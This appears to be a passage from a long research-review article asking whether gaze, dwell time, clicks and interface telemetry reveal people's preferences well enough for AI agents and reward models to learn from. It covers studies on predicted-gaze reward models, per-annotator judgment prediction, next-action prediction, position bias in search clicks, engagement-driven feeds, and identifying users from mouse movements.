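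Some researchers have already used word-level gaze in training. According to the review *Integrating Cognitive Processing Signals into Language Models* (2025), the first study to combine gaze with explicit feedback was by Kiegeland and colleagues, who used gaze to build a DPO dataset for generating text with a particular sentiment. *EyeMulator* (2025) uses the gaze of 27 programmers to weight each part of a program when a language model learns to work with code. Its version for preference training gives feedback on individual words and symbols. *AlEYEgnment* (2025) reports that gaze data improved a model's judgments of whether sentences are grammatical. In these last two studies, gaze may help a model focus on informative parts of the text, which is useful but different from learning what a reader wants.

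### Gaze generated by a model

Recording people is expensive, so several researchers use a model that predicts how long a typical reader would look at each word. Lopez-Cardona, Segura and colleagues (2024) do this in *Seeing Eye to AI* with a method called GazeReward. A small model, trained on recordings of people reading ordinary English text, estimates reading times for a prompt and an answer. Another network converts these estimates into the form the reward model uses internally to represent text. The reward model then receives the text and the converted estimates together, and learns to score answers from human labels as usual.

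When the starting model was Llama 3 8B Instruct, all six ways of adding predicted gaze improved accuracy on both sets of held-out comparisons. The best version raised accuracy from 65.9 to 70.2 percent on one set and from 54.7 to 62.3 percent on the other. These are predictions about new comparisons, so they avoid the limitation of a readout, but they use predicted gaze rather than traces recorded from people.

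Predicted gaze can't contain information about a particular reader, because the small model computes it from the text alone:

P(first answer preferred | text, predicted gaze) = P(first answer preferred | text)

A perfect reward model would therefore gain nothing from the predictions. An imperfect one might, if they directed it to informative words that it would otherwise have to learn to identify from a few thousand labels. This would help the model use the text better without adding new evidence about preferences.

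The experiment doesn't show that gaze produced even this benefit. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues compared GazeReward with the same reward model without the extra input. They didn't test other inputs to the extra network, such as word length, which is strongly related to reading time. Kaufmann and colleagues' experiment shows why such a control matters, since random rankings did as well as recorded decision times.

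The largest improvement was on RewardBench, an earlier version of the benchmark that Kaufmann and colleagues used, where a reward model based on Mistral 7B went from 41.2 to 60.5 percent. Random guessing would score about 50 percent, so most of that gain might only make up for a poor baseline.

GazeReward stopped at the reward model. Galliamov, Titov and Pershin (2025), in *Enhancing RLHF with Human Gaze Modeling*, went on to train language models with predicted gaze. One of their methods uses a reward model like GazeReward. The other keeps an ordinary reward model but divides its score among the words of the answer:

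reward for word *i* = *R* × exp(*t*ᵢ) / sum of exp(*t*ⱼ) over all words *j*

Here *R* is the score for the whole answer and *t*ᵢ is the predicted reading time for word *i*. A reward model that was not used in the training scored the results.

| Method | LLaMA 7B: final score | LLaMA 7B: steps needed | Mistral 7B: final score | Mistral 7B: steps needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1.09 | 41 | 1.21 | 53 |
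| Reward model with predicted gaze | 1.19 | 28 | 1.10 | 29 |
| Reward divided by predicted gaze | 1.22 | 22 | 1.16 | 31 |

Both methods reached their final performance in far fewer steps, but the final scores were similar given how much they varied over three runs. Predicted gaze therefore made training faster without clearly improving the language model. With another training algorithm, the speed-up was about 1.3 times.

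The second method may be faster simply because it gives the language model feedback on every word. Galliamov and colleagues report average gaze scores of 0.27 for verbs, 0.23 for nouns and 0.04 for words such as "the". With scores of that size, the formula would divide the reward for a phrase of a verb, "the" and a noun into 36, 29 and 35 percent, close to equal thirds. An earlier method by Chan and colleagues, which divides the reward according to the reward model's own attention, also speeds up training. Galliamov and colleagues cite that method but didn't compare theirs with it or with an equal division. If an equal division were just as fast, predicted gaze would have contributed nothing to the second method's speed-up.

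## Can traces tell an agent what the same person will choose next?

Chang and colleagues' program guessed a choice from a recording of that same choice, but an agent booking next month's flight has only its user's earlier searches to learn from. In the most direct test so far, telemetry from earlier decisions did not help predict later ones.

*PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a language model could predict how a particular annotator would judge a new pair of chatbot answers from examples of that annotator's earlier judgments. Adding interface telemetry to the examples made the predictions slightly worse, while adding the annotator's spoken reasoning improved them.

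### Predicting how one annotator will judge

Thirty-two professional annotators compared pairs of answers from a public Anthropic dataset. They marked the more helpful answer in one task and the more harmless answer in the other, and could choose "neutral" in both. Each task had 21 annotators, and ten people did both tasks. Each annotator made 100 judgments per task, for a total of 4,200. The web page logged their clicks, scrolling, pauses and cursor movements. Afterwards, the annotators watched replays of their own sessions and explained their decisions aloud.

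For each annotator, the researchers kept 60 judgments for testing and drew examples from the other 40. A language model saw one, two, four or eight examples, then predicted whether the annotator would prefer the first answer in a new pair, the second, or neither. The new pair came without a trace, so traces could help only if those in the examples revealed something about the annotator that also applied to the new pair. The results below are averages across the numbers of examples and four models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and Amazon Nova Premier). Random guessing would be right 33.3 percent of the time.

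| Content of each example | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | 45.2% | 49.6% |
| Judgment | 48.9% | 50.1% |
| Judgment and telemetry | 45.7% | 49.2% |
| Judgment and reasoning | 50.5% | 53.7% |
| Judgment, telemetry and reasoning | 46.9% | 51.0% |

Compared with judgments alone, the loss from telemetry was statistically significant for harmlessness but not helpfulness. The gain from reasoning was significant for helpfulness but not harmlessness.

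He and colleagues recommend Claude 3.5 Sonnet with eight examples that include reasoning. It reached 58.1 percent on harmlessness, almost ten points more than the same model without examples, and 55.8 percent on helpfulness, a gain of almost six points. These gains are probably overestimates, because the researchers picked this combination from the 64 they tried. After they corrected for the number of comparisons, only three of the 64 gains on harmlessness and none on helpfulness remained significant.

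The examples did contain some information about individuals, since replacing an annotator's examples with another annotator's lowered average accuracy by 2.8 points on harmlessness and 4.4 on helpfulness. But always guessing the label that the annotator uses most often worked about as well as using the language models. Averaged over all 64 combinations, the models were 1.9 points less accurate than this guess on harmlessness and 4.2 points more accurate on helpfulness, and neither difference was statistically significant. With reasoning in the examples, the models would be ahead by roughly half a point on harmlessness and seven points on helpfulness.

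The design put the models at a disadvantage in that comparison. Where possible, half of the examples in the first step were neutral judgments, whatever the annotator's habits, so the examples didn't show whether someone chose "neutral" 80 percent of the time or 20 percent. An agent with a person's full record could count how often they chose it. Annotators chose "neutral" in 44 percent of the harmlessness judgments, while the models predicted it in only 10 to 20 percent, even when given examples.

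He and colleagues also looked at cases in which an annotator disagreed with the majority of the three people who judged the same pair. The models predicted the annotator's label in 36 to 37 percent of these cases. Always predicting the majority's label would get every case wrong, but random guessing would get a third right, so this is weak evidence that the models had learned what made an annotator unusual.

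### Why the raw logs may have hurt

The models received the telemetry as a list of events. A typical entry recorded the start and end screen coordinates of a cursor movement, its time, and the part of the page where it happened. To find out that an annotator spent twice as long on the first answer as on the second, a model would have to add up time differences across many entries, then work out what this implied about a different pair of answers. The page also revealed its content in stages, so some clicks reflect its design more than the annotator.

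He and colleagues suggest that the link between logged events and a person's reasons is indirect and varies between people and tasks. They limit their conclusion to raw event logs and say summaries such as total dwell time or number of rereadings might work better. Jo and Hyun (2026), in *From Logs to Agents*, make a similar argument about creative software, where a log of clicks and changed settings is hard to interpret as "creative intent". The experiment also used models that are now old, and newer ones may be better at reading long logs.

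Summaries might not be enough, though. A summary could show that an annotator usually rereads the answer they choose, but not whether they prefer short answers or cautious ones, which a model needs to know to judge a new pair. Annotators can state such criteria when they explain their judgments, but each explanation took about five minutes. The judgment itself took just under a minute, and the telemetry added no time.

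The trace may also have contributed to the better result. Annotators gave their explanations while watching a replay of what they had done, which may have reminded them of their reasons. The experiment didn't collect any explanations without a replay, so it can't show how much the replay helped. If it did help, an agent might learn more from a trace by asking the person about it ("You went back to the layover twice. Was it too long?") than by interpreting it alone.

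### Statements about a person

Some systems translate a record into ordinary sentences before using it. *Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (Shaikh, Sapkota and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that takes screenshots while a person works. One model transcribes each screenshot, and another writes statements about the person, gives each a confidence score, and revises them as new evidence arrives. If the person keeps switching from a paper they are writing to ice cream recipes, the program might write that ice cream distracts them.

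In the first test, 18 people gave the program their last 200 emails and judged 76 percent of its statements to be true. One error came from a phishing email, which the program wrongly treated as evidence of a participant's interests. Simpler versions of the program did almost as well, at 73 and 74 percent, but the full version's confidence scores were more reliable. In the second test, the program monitored five people's screens for five days. They accepted 79 percent of the statements they checked and rated a quarter of the program's suggestions as strong or excellent.

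A true statement about a person may not help an agent choose for them. The program described one participant as a likely frequent traveller because of emails about airline bonuses, but that is little help in predicting whether they would book flight A or flight B. People also tend to accept vague descriptions of themselves, so a stricter test would mix in statements about other people and count how many of these the participants accepted.

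*Behavior Latticing* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a program designed to infer why people do things. It first groups one day's observations into possible motives, then groups the motives from several days into broader ones. One observation can support several motives. For example, doing small administrative tasks might suggest that someone takes on too much, or that they are avoiding something harder.

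Nine people gave 174 ratings to these statements and to statements from the General User Model, the earlier program. On a scale from −3 to 3, the new statements averaged 1.17 for revealing something important about the person, compared with −0.37 for the old ones. The new statements averaged 1.30 for accuracy and the old ones 1.72, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance.

Zhao and colleagues then built an agent called Dawn that uses the inferred motives. It watched 12 other people for at least four days and proposed ways to help them with their work. A comparison agent had only the facts relevant to each task. For a student preparing a doctoral presentation, the comparison agent offered an outline, and Dawn offered a list of questions that the committee might ask. Across 140 proposals, participants rated Dawn's as better at addressing their underlying needs (4.60 versus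 3.84 on a seven-point scale). They rated the two agents' proposals as equally useful for the immediate task.

This is some evidence that a record of behaviour can help an agent serve someone better, even when it doesn't predict what they would otherwise have done. But participants only rated proposals, and the study didn't test whether their work improved. The program also overinterpreted what it observed. It reported that cooking with friends was getting in the way of one participant's research, but he disagreed that this was a problem. Another participant said that the program had observed her only during spring break.

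### Predicting what someone does next

Shaikh, Teutschbein and colleagues (2026) tested predictions of later behaviour in *Learning Next Action Predictors from Human-Computer Interaction*. They used a model to turn a month of phone screenshots from 20 people into about 360,000 short descriptions of actions. For each person, they trained a program called LongNAP on the first two weeks and tested it on the fourth week. LongNAP reads the 16 most recent actions, looks up notes it made earlier about the person and predicts the next eight actions. An action lasts about 15 seconds on average, so the predictions cover roughly two minutes.

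Another language model scored each forecast from 0 to 1 for its similarity to what the person did. LongNAP averaged 0.38, and the best alternative, Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash with access to similar past actions, averaged 0.27. About 17 percent of LongNAP's forecasts scored at least 0.5, which roughly means that the main actions were right even if details or their order differed. That share was 26 percent among the tenth of its forecasts with the highest confidence.

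Past behaviour therefore helps predict the same person's behaviour weeks later. But much of what LongNAP predicts may be routine, such as which app someone opens after silencing an alarm. A routine can reflect a preference, a work schedule or a default setting. The record also mixes what people looked at with what they chose, so the result doesn't show how much data on what they looked at improves the predictions.

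Shopping data are closer to the booking agent's problem. For *OPeRA*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025) recorded 51 people shopping on Amazon over four weeks. Their browser extension logged 28,904 actions in 692 sessions and occasionally prompted people to explain what they had just done. The shoppers also filled in a questionnaire about their background, personality and shopping habits. Two thirds of the actions were scrolling. The researchers removed these before the test because text-based models might handle them poorly, but this probably discarded much of the evidence about what people had read.

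Four language models were then tested on predicting a shopper's exact next action from the session so far. GPT-4.1 from OpenAI was the most accurate, at about 22 percent, and the others ranged from 8 to 16 percent. The questionnaire made little difference. GPT-4.1 scored 21.5 percent with it and 22.1 percent without it. The shoppers' explanations of earlier actions slightly raised the accuracy of two models and lowered that of the other two. Most errors were predictions of a click on the wrong thing. Shoppers left without buying 40 times in the test data, but the models rarely predicted this, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet never did.

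Later work has improved on these results. *Beyond Offline A/B Testing* (2026) reports that a method called ContextSim made large gains on the same dataset. *Inverse Theory of Mind Modeling for Content Recommendation* (2026) describes a program that writes a profile of each shopper from their browsing. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 11.8 percent accuracy with these profiles, against 8.8 percent with profiles based on the shoppers' own questionnaire answers. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 25.7 percent with the inferred profiles.

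This is one of the few comparisons between what people do and how they describe themselves. But it covered only 15 shoppers, and a general questionnaire is a weaker baseline than an instruction written for the task. Browsing also includes clicks on products, which are choices, so the advantage may not come from the search itself. All the shopping tests involve predicting the next step of a session that has already begun.

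*PersonalAlign* (2026) deals with requests that leave something out, like the request for the cheapest flight that Ellis and Huang describe. The researchers went through 20,000 records of phone use and labelled 775 preferences and 215 routines. An agent had to use the records to fill the gaps in vague instructions and to suggest actions before the user asked. A memory that organised the records into preferences and routines improved performance by 15.7 percent on vague instructions and 7.3 percent on suggestions. Because the correct answers came from the researchers' labels, the test measures whether an agent can find patterns in someone's past behaviour, even though the person may no longer want to repeat them.

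### Goals and strategies

A trace may show what someone is trying to do better than it shows what they like. Holter, Stähle and colleagues (2026), in *From Interaction to Intent*, recorded people's mouse movements as they explored charts of complex data. People studying one cluster of points moved the mouse very differently from people looking for outliers. A program could recognise the goal even with new datasets and kinds of chart, provided the log included the context of each action, which supports the idea that little can be inferred from coordinates alone.

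Robots can use gaze in a similar way. Suppose someone shows a robot how to pour water into one of two cups. If the person looks at the blue cup, the robot can predict where the water will go before the pouring starts. The look identifies the goal of this movement, but the person may have no preference for blue cups.

Strategies might also carry over from one decision to the next. Mouselab-MDP, the method that Jain and colleagues use to study planning, extends the information board to decisions with several steps. (MDP stands for Markov decision process, a series of decisions in which each move determines a reward and the next position.) A player guides a spider through a web with 12 locations, each hiding a gain or loss of up to $48. The web has six possible routes, each three steps long. Before moving, the player can pay $1 to reveal any location. The largest gains and losses are at the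 ends of the routes, so it makes sense to look there first.

Jain and colleagues compare each player's clicks with 79 strategies and use Bayes' rule to find the most probable one. In a simplified case, one player checks only the six endpoints and another checks all 12 locations, both in random order. The first player would click three particular endpoints in a particular order with probability 1/6 × 1/5 × 1/4, or 1 in 120, and the second with probability 1/12 × 1/11 × 1/10, or 1 in 1,320. Seeing those three clicks therefore favours the first strategy by 11 to 1. The full method also allows for mistakes and for changes of strategy between rounds. It recovered the strategies of simulated players accurately, and with real players it detected the effects of feedback and of the structure of the web.

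A strategy inferred this way probably carries over to similar problems, but less well to problems with a different structure. Jain and colleagues found that strategies varied between people, between environments, and with practice. One player first checked only the nearest locations and later learned to check the endpoints. The player presumably preferred more money throughout, but the game supplied that preference. Real tastes are less stable, so a fair comparison would have to track both tastes and strategies as people move between different kinds of problem.

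An agent shouldn't always copy a person's search strategy, even a stable one. An agent can search with much less effort than a person, so it has less need of shortcuts. Suppose the traveller ignores every flight above $400, and an hour of layover bothers them as much as paying $40 more. Flight B, at $390 with a one-hour layover, is then equivalent to a nonstop flight at $430. A nonstop flight at $410 would suit them better if they don't mind its departure time, but an agent that copied their cutoff would never consider it. Knowing the strategy still helps the agent interpret past bookings.

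### When the agent does the searching

If a traveller asks an agent to book a flight, the agent opens the pages and compares the layovers, and the traveller leaves only an instruction and perhaps an approval. The more people delegate their searches, the less an agent can learn about them from search records. LongNAP's phone recordings date from spring 2021, before people could hand such tasks to chatbots, so a recording made today might contain less searching and more instructions.

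The traces that remain may also be misleading. People will probably keep searching for themselves when a decision is unusual or enjoyable, or when they are dissatisfied with the agent, and those searches may reveal little about what they want from the routine bookings they delegate. A website could also mistake the agent's clicks for the traveller's and infer the traveller's preferences from the agent's habits.

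An agent could show the traveller a shortlist and record how they look through it. But if every flight on the list has a layover under two hours, the record won't show whether they would accept a four-hour layover to save $80. The agent could include an occasional flight that it predicts the traveller will reject, or ask them to do every tenth search themselves. Both options would take up some of the time the agent was supposed to save the traveller.

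Corrections may be the best replacement for a trace. Zhao and colleagues describe a user who asked ChatGPT to revise a paper, then rejected the new draft as "too pretentious" and asked it only to refine the text. An agent can learn more about the user's taste from that remark than from a log of how long they looked at the draft. But the agent gets a correction only after it makes a mistake and the user notices.

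### The experiment that is still missing

Nobody has yet compared how well choices, instructions and traces from the same people each predict their later decisions. Ellis and Huang didn't record traces. Yang and colleagues tracked eye movements but didn't ask for instructions. The study by He and colleagues combined judgments with telemetry, but its annotators explained past decisions rather than writing instructions for future ones.

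The missing experiment could use flights. Each participant would make about 20 bookings on a page that records what they inspect, then write an instruction for an agent. Some weeks later, they would choose among new flights. In the meantime, copies of the same agent would predict those choices from different information:

| Information about the participant | Purpose |
|---|---|
| None | Shows how far general knowledge gets |
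| Past choices | Measures revealed preference |
| Written instruction | Measures stated preference |
| Trace without the final choices | Shows what the search reveals alone |
| Choices and instruction | Sets the standard that a trace has to beat |
| Choices, instruction and trace | Shows what the trace adds |
| Choices, instruction and another person's trace | Checks that the gain comes from this person's search |

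The other person in the last row should have made similar choices, so that the two records differ mainly in how the people searched. The researchers should test both raw logs and summaries, and compare every agent with a simple rule that predicts the person's most frequent kind of choice, such as the cheapest flight.

The new flights should appear on a different page that shows every important fact clearly. Otherwise, predictions from a trace could be accurate just because the traveller overlooks the layover again. Some choices should appear twice to show how consistent people are, which limits how accurate any prediction could be. Participants could also say, after seeing all the details, which flight they would want an agent to book, so that predicting their mistakes isn't counted as serving them well.

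The study would have to be large, because adding a trace may improve predictions only slightly. Suppose each person makes 13 new choices, as in Ellis and Huang's experiment, and adding the trace changes whether the prediction is right for 20 percent of those choices. If these changes are independent, a study of 267 people would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a gain in accuracy of about two percentage points. Detecting a one-point gain with the same probability would require about 1,200 people.

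## When is attention a poor guide to preference?

People look at things because they like them, but also because the things are at the top of the page, hard to understand or alarming. A log of dwell times records all these looks in the same way, so an agent that learns from such logs has to work out which looks come from liking. Even when people keep looking by choice, they may later wish they hadn't.

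### Position on the page

The position of a web search result affects how often people click on it. *Evaluating the Accuracy of Implicit Feedback from Clicks and Query Reformulations* (Joachims, Granka and colleagues, 2007) reports a study in which Cornell students used Google to answer ten questions while an eye tracker recorded which results they looked at. The students looked at the first two results about equally often but clicked on the first far more often.

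This could simply be because Google put the better result first. The researchers therefore ran a second round with new students, in which a program swapped the top two results for some and reversed the order of all the results on the page for others. None of the students suspected anything. Judges then rated how relevant each result looked. The table covers the cases in which a student clicked on only one of the top two results.

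| Order of results | More relevant result | Clicked the first | Clicked the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's | First | 19 | 1 |
| Google's | Second | 5 | 2 |
| Top two swapped | First | 15 | 1 |
| Top two swapped | Second | 10 | 7 |

The more relevant result got 34 of 36 clicks when it was at the top, but only 9 of 24 when it was second. The numbers are small, but the difference is too large to be chance. Joachims and colleagues think the students trusted Google's ranking. Students who saw the reversed page also clicked on less relevant results on average, so clicks also depend on the quality of the alternatives.

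For these reasons, Joachims and colleagues argue for treating a click as a comparison between results rather than a sign that the clicked result is good. People mostly read from the top down, so someone who clicks on the third result has probably seen the first two and passed over them. We can infer that they prefer the third result to the ones they skipped, but we can't infer anything from a click on the first result. In the first round, these inferences matched the judges' preferences 80.8 percent of the time, while two judges agreed with each other 89.5 percent of the time. Swapping or reversing the results did not significantly change the accuracy of the inferences.

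Another rule infers that people prefer the result they clicked to the unclicked one just below it. It was right 84.1 percent of the time in the first round, but only 70 percent when the results were shown in reverse order. Much of its apparent accuracy came from Google's ranking, since someone who always clicked the first result would have made the rule right 62.4 percent of the time.

If a page lists flights A, B and C in that order, a click on B is evidence that the traveller prefers B to A, but not that they prefer B to C, because they may not have read C. The evidence is weaker for flights than for search results, because judges can agree on which page answers a factual question but not on which flight a particular traveller would like.

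A site can also correct for position by giving clicks different weights. Suppose it lists flights in random order and finds that the top flight gets 20 clicks per 100 searches and the fifth gets 5. A click in fifth place should then count four times as much as one at the top. Weights based only on how often people look at each position would be less accurate. The students looked at the top two results about equally, so such weights would not have corrected for their trust in the ranking. Any set of weights also reflects average behaviour, so it would overcorrect for a traveller who always reads the whole list.

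### Goals and visual features

Psychologists distinguish goal-driven attention, in which people look for what they need, from stimulus-driven attention, in which something on the page catches the eye. Orquin and Mueller Loose's review *Attention and choice* (2013) compares eye-tracking evidence with four kinds of decision theory and concludes that none accounts adequately for the role of attention. *The Visual Environment and Attention in Decision Making* estimates how strongly each factor is related to where people look:

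| Factor | Correlation with looking, all studies | Most precise tenth of studies |
|---|---|---|
| Central position | 0.43 | 0.67 |
| Larger size | 0.35 | 0.43 |
| Fewer competing items | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Visual salience (how much an item stands out) | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| Task instructions | 0.35 | 0.21 |
| Preference for an option or attribute | 0.36 | 0.31 |

A correlation of 0.36 means that preference accounts for about 13 percent of the variation in looking, but the share can be much smaller. The *Supplemental Appendix* to Orquin, Lahm and Stojić (2021) lists a study by Gidlöf and colleagues in which 260 people wore eye-tracking glasses while choosing consumer products. Before correction for measurement error, the correlation with looking was 0.10 for preference, compared with 0.52 for central position, 0.46 for size and 0.02 for salience.

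Salience may matter less than position because its effect is brief. In *Oculomotor Evidence for Top-Down Control following the Initial Saccade*, Siebold, van Zoest and Donk (2011) had people search a display for a target. Salience affected people's first eye movement if they made it soon after the display appeared, but not if they made it after about 250 milliseconds. Salience never affected their second eye movement. If the same is true of booking pages, bold type would mainly influence the first glance, though a traveller browsing without a clear goal might be easier to distract.

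Practice also reduces the effect of a page's format on attention. Orquin, Bagger and Mueller Loose (2013), in *Learning affects top down and bottom up modulation of eye movements*, had 68 people make 48 choices among yoghurts, shown either in one of two kinds of table or as realistic products. As the experiment went on, people looked more at the attributes they cared about, and the format had less effect on where they looked. What a person looks at on their first visit to a site may therefore be a worse guide to their preferences than what they look at on their tenth.

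### Rejecting, checking and reading

Goal-driven attention can mislead too, because the goal may be to reject something. Kovach, Sutterer and colleagues (2014), in *Two systems drive attention to rewards*, asked people either to pick the item they liked more and keep it, or to pick the item they liked less and discard it. In both cases, their gaze moved towards the item they were about to pick. A traveller who narrows down a list of flights by crossing some off may therefore look longest at the ones they are rejecting.

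People also look at information to check for errors, as when someone rereads the departure date before paying to make sure they haven't booked the wrong day. No single correction would remove the effects of such tasks, because the correlation between task instructions and looking ranges from about zero to 0.87 across studies.

Difficult wording slows people down whether or not they like what it describes. That may be partly why readers in the OASST-ETC experiment spent longer per word on lower-ranked answers, though the experiment didn't isolate the effect of wording. Surprising claims can also slow readers, as when one annotator lingered over a mention of mayonnaise as a weapon.

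People may also look at something out of habit. *Value-based attentional capture affects multi-alternative decision making* didn't test habit directly, but it found that people spent more time looking at high-value items even when they knew those items were unavailable, and that these items slowed their decisions. Similarly, a traveller might look first at their usual airline, although its flight is sold out, and take longer to choose as a result. The look does reflect a liking for that airline, but a program could mistake the delay for hesitation between the remaining flights.

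People can look at information for a long time without taking it in. Wedel and colleagues describe inattentional blindness, in which people fail to notice something they have looked at because their attention is on another task.

### Three explanations for one long look

Suppose the page describes flight A's layover as "4 hours, self-transfer", and the traveller looks at this for six seconds. They may like the long layover because a friend lives in the connecting city. They may dislike it and be deciding whether saving $80 makes up for it. Or they may not know that "self-transfer" means collecting their bags and checking in again. The dwell time is the same in all three cases, but two further observations would distinguish them:

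| Explanation | Choice between A and the same flight with a one-hour layover | Look at the layover when the page explains "self-transfer" |
|---|---|---|
| Likes the long layover | Four hours | Still long |
| Dislikes the long layover | One hour | Still long |
| Doesn't understand the label | Could be either | Much shorter |

The two flights must have the same price and departure time, or the choice between them could reflect those differences instead. An agent will rarely find two such flights on sale, so it would usually have to ask a hypothetical question.

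### Engagement and considered preference

These errors concern why someone looked. A different problem arises when people keep choosing to look at something they don't want on reflection. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare this to a party guest who eats a whole bowl of potato chips. The host might refill the bowl even though the guest was hoping someone would take it away.

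In their model, a person views items on a platform one after another. Each item has an average value *v* while the person is still interested, and takes time that would be worth *W* elsewhere. After each item, their interest continues with probability *q*. Once it ends, they gain nothing more, but may still go on to the next item on impulse, with probability *p*. The averages are

items viewed = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

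net benefit = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

The terms with *q* cover the time the person wants to spend, and the terms with *p* cover the time they spend on impulse afterwards. People anticipate this and stay away if the net benefit would be negative. For *v* = 1.5, *W* = 1 and *q* = 0.9, the results are:

| Probability of continuing on impulse | Items viewed | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|
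| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.83 | 15 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 (stays away) | 0 |

A platform that measures only the length of visits would see steady improvement until people suddenly quit. Visits would also reach 14 items if the platform kept the content interesting for longer, with no impulsive viewing, but the net benefit would then be 7 instead of 1. The platform can't distinguish these cases by visit length. In this model, the decision to visit at all is better evidence of preference, because the person makes it on reflection.

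More engagement can be beneficial even when it comes partly from impulse. If *v* also rises by 0.4 times *p*, because more tempting content is more enjoyable, the net benefit grows from 5 to 6 as *p* goes from 0 to 0.5. It then falls to zero when *p* is about 0.9, and visits are longest at that point, at nearly 19 items.

The model shows that a platform can harm people even if its operators want only to help them. But the model assumes that people's reflective preferences are their real ones, and it can't be used to estimate how common the problem is.

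*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) provides field evidence from 806 Twitter users. The researchers collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm had picked for each person and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. They mixed the two sets and asked the person whether they wanted to see tweets like each one. The algorithm ranked tweets by predicted engagement, such as replying to a tweet or spending at least two minutes on it.

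Overall, people rated the algorithm's picks only 0.06 standard deviations higher than the recent tweets, and they rated its political picks 0.18 standard deviations lower than the recent political tweets. The algorithm's picks also expressed 0.47 standard deviations more anger. Twitter had found in its own experiments that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site. Engagement therefore gives some information about what people say they want, but people can engage more with content that provokes them even when they say they want it less.

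Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, found a similar gap among 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter). They compared each person's stated values, such as tradition or caring for others, with the values expressed in posts. Stated values had an average correlation of 0.30 with the values in posts from accounts the person followed, but −0.15 with the values the algorithm promoted.

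The posts that people liked or reposted tended to match their values, with correlations of 0.22 to 0.41, but the posts they replied to hardly did (−0.07 for Democrats and 0.06 for Republicans). One explanation is that people reply to disagree. Replies made up only 6.8 percent of engagement, but X can give a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Epstein and colleagues have not tested whether this weighting causes the mismatch, and their engagement data come from only 149 people.

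### Training a system to raise dwell time

Platforms that earn money from advertising want people to stay, but *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good* points out that the goal of keeping users entertained is too general to determine which post to show next. Dwell time is a convenient substitute because a program can measure it for every item.

Suppose dwell time has a correlation of 0.36 with liking, and everything else that affects dwell time is unrelated to liking. If a program picks a page with a dwell time two standard deviations above average, we should expect people to like that page 0.72 standard deviations more than average. The other causes of long dwell times, such as size and confusing wording, should together be about 1.87 standard deviations above average, so the program selects for them much more strongly than for liking.

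The results get worse if the program can also change the pages. A booking site that tests different labels might find that "self-transfer" holds travellers' attention for longer than "collect your bags and check in again", and switch to the unclear label everywhere, even though nobody would like the flights any better. After many such changes, differences in dwell time would depend mostly on how the site presents each flight, and the original correlation of 0.36 would no longer hold. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes unreliable once people use it as a target. More data on dwell time wouldn't reveal the problem, so the site would need another measure, such as complaints, cancellations or survey answers.

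### Remedies and their limits

Randomising the layout separates the effect of position from the effect of liking, but only on average over many searches. If a page lists three flights in random order, a given airline's flight has a 13 percent chance of never appearing at the top in five searches. An agent with one user may therefore have too little data. Randomising also puts bad flights at the top, which wastes people's time, and travellers who notice may stop trusting the order and search differently.

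Calibrating for each person means comparing a look with that person's usual behaviour. A six-second look is more unusual from someone who normally spends one second on a cell than from someone who normally spends five. This corrects for reading speed, but it can also remove evidence of the preference. If a traveller always spends a long time on prices because they care about money, subtracting their average would make price seem unimportant. *Individual and contextual effects of attention in risky choice* separates gaze data into a part specific to the person and a part that depends on the situation, and finds that both relate to how much risk people take. The calibration tasks should also have real consequences, since Wedel and colleagues report that people then use up to 20 percent more of the information they see.

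A short follow-up question can reveal why someone looked. Milli and colleagues describe a workshop at which experts from seven platforms agreed that using surveys about individual posts in ranking can help platforms keep users. But few people answer such surveys, so the answers are harder to predict than clicks. Stated preferences also have drawbacks. When Milli and colleagues reranked the tweets by what people said they wanted, the result was less angry and less partisan, but the drop in partisanship came almost entirely from showing fewer tweets from the other political side.

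The safest approach is probably to treat a long look as a sign of uncertainty, not preference. In Stewart, Hermens and Matthews's *Eye Movements in Risky Choice*, people made more eye movements when the gambles were similar, and little else about their eye movements varied systematically between choices.

Suppose an agent estimates that the traveller would pay $40 to avoid an hour of layover, with a standard deviation of $10. If we ignore the departure times, B is better than A when the true figure is above about $27, so booking B has about a 9 percent chance of being wrong. After seeing the six-second look, the agent could keep its estimate at $40 but double the standard deviation to $20. That chance then rises to about 25 percent, which may be enough to justify asking the traveller.

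If the traveller was only checking the layover, the agent's question wastes a few seconds, which is a smaller mistake than booking the wrong flight. But the agent would still have to learn how much less certain a long look should make it, and it would ask too many questions of someone who reads slowly.

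## What else do these records disclose, and what protects people?

An agent that allows for slow reading first has to learn how fast its user reads, which has nothing to do with flights. Someone may read slowly because of age, poor sleep, dyslexia or an unfamiliar language. Traces contain a lot of personal information like this, and people can do little to withhold it because many eye movements and small hand movements are involuntary.

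### What researchers have inferred

The best-supported inference from these records is the user's identity. Li, Devlen and Hou (2026), in *Temporal Image Representations for Mouse Dynamics Authentication*, turned cursor movements into pictures and trained image-recognition networks to tell whether a given user had made the movements. Each picture covered 125 cursor positions, and the program combined several pictures before deciding. Their best equal error rates on four public datasets ranged from 0.59 to 12.70 percent. The equal error rate is the error rate at the setting where the program rejects the real user as often as it accepts someone else.

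An error rate of 5 percent is low enough to help check whether the person at a computer is still the one who logged in. A program with that error rate is less useful for finding out which of 1,000 people left an anonymous record, because it would also match about 50 of the others. The networks generally did better when the pictures showed where on the screen the cursor had been, so they may have partly recognised people's monitors or usual software.

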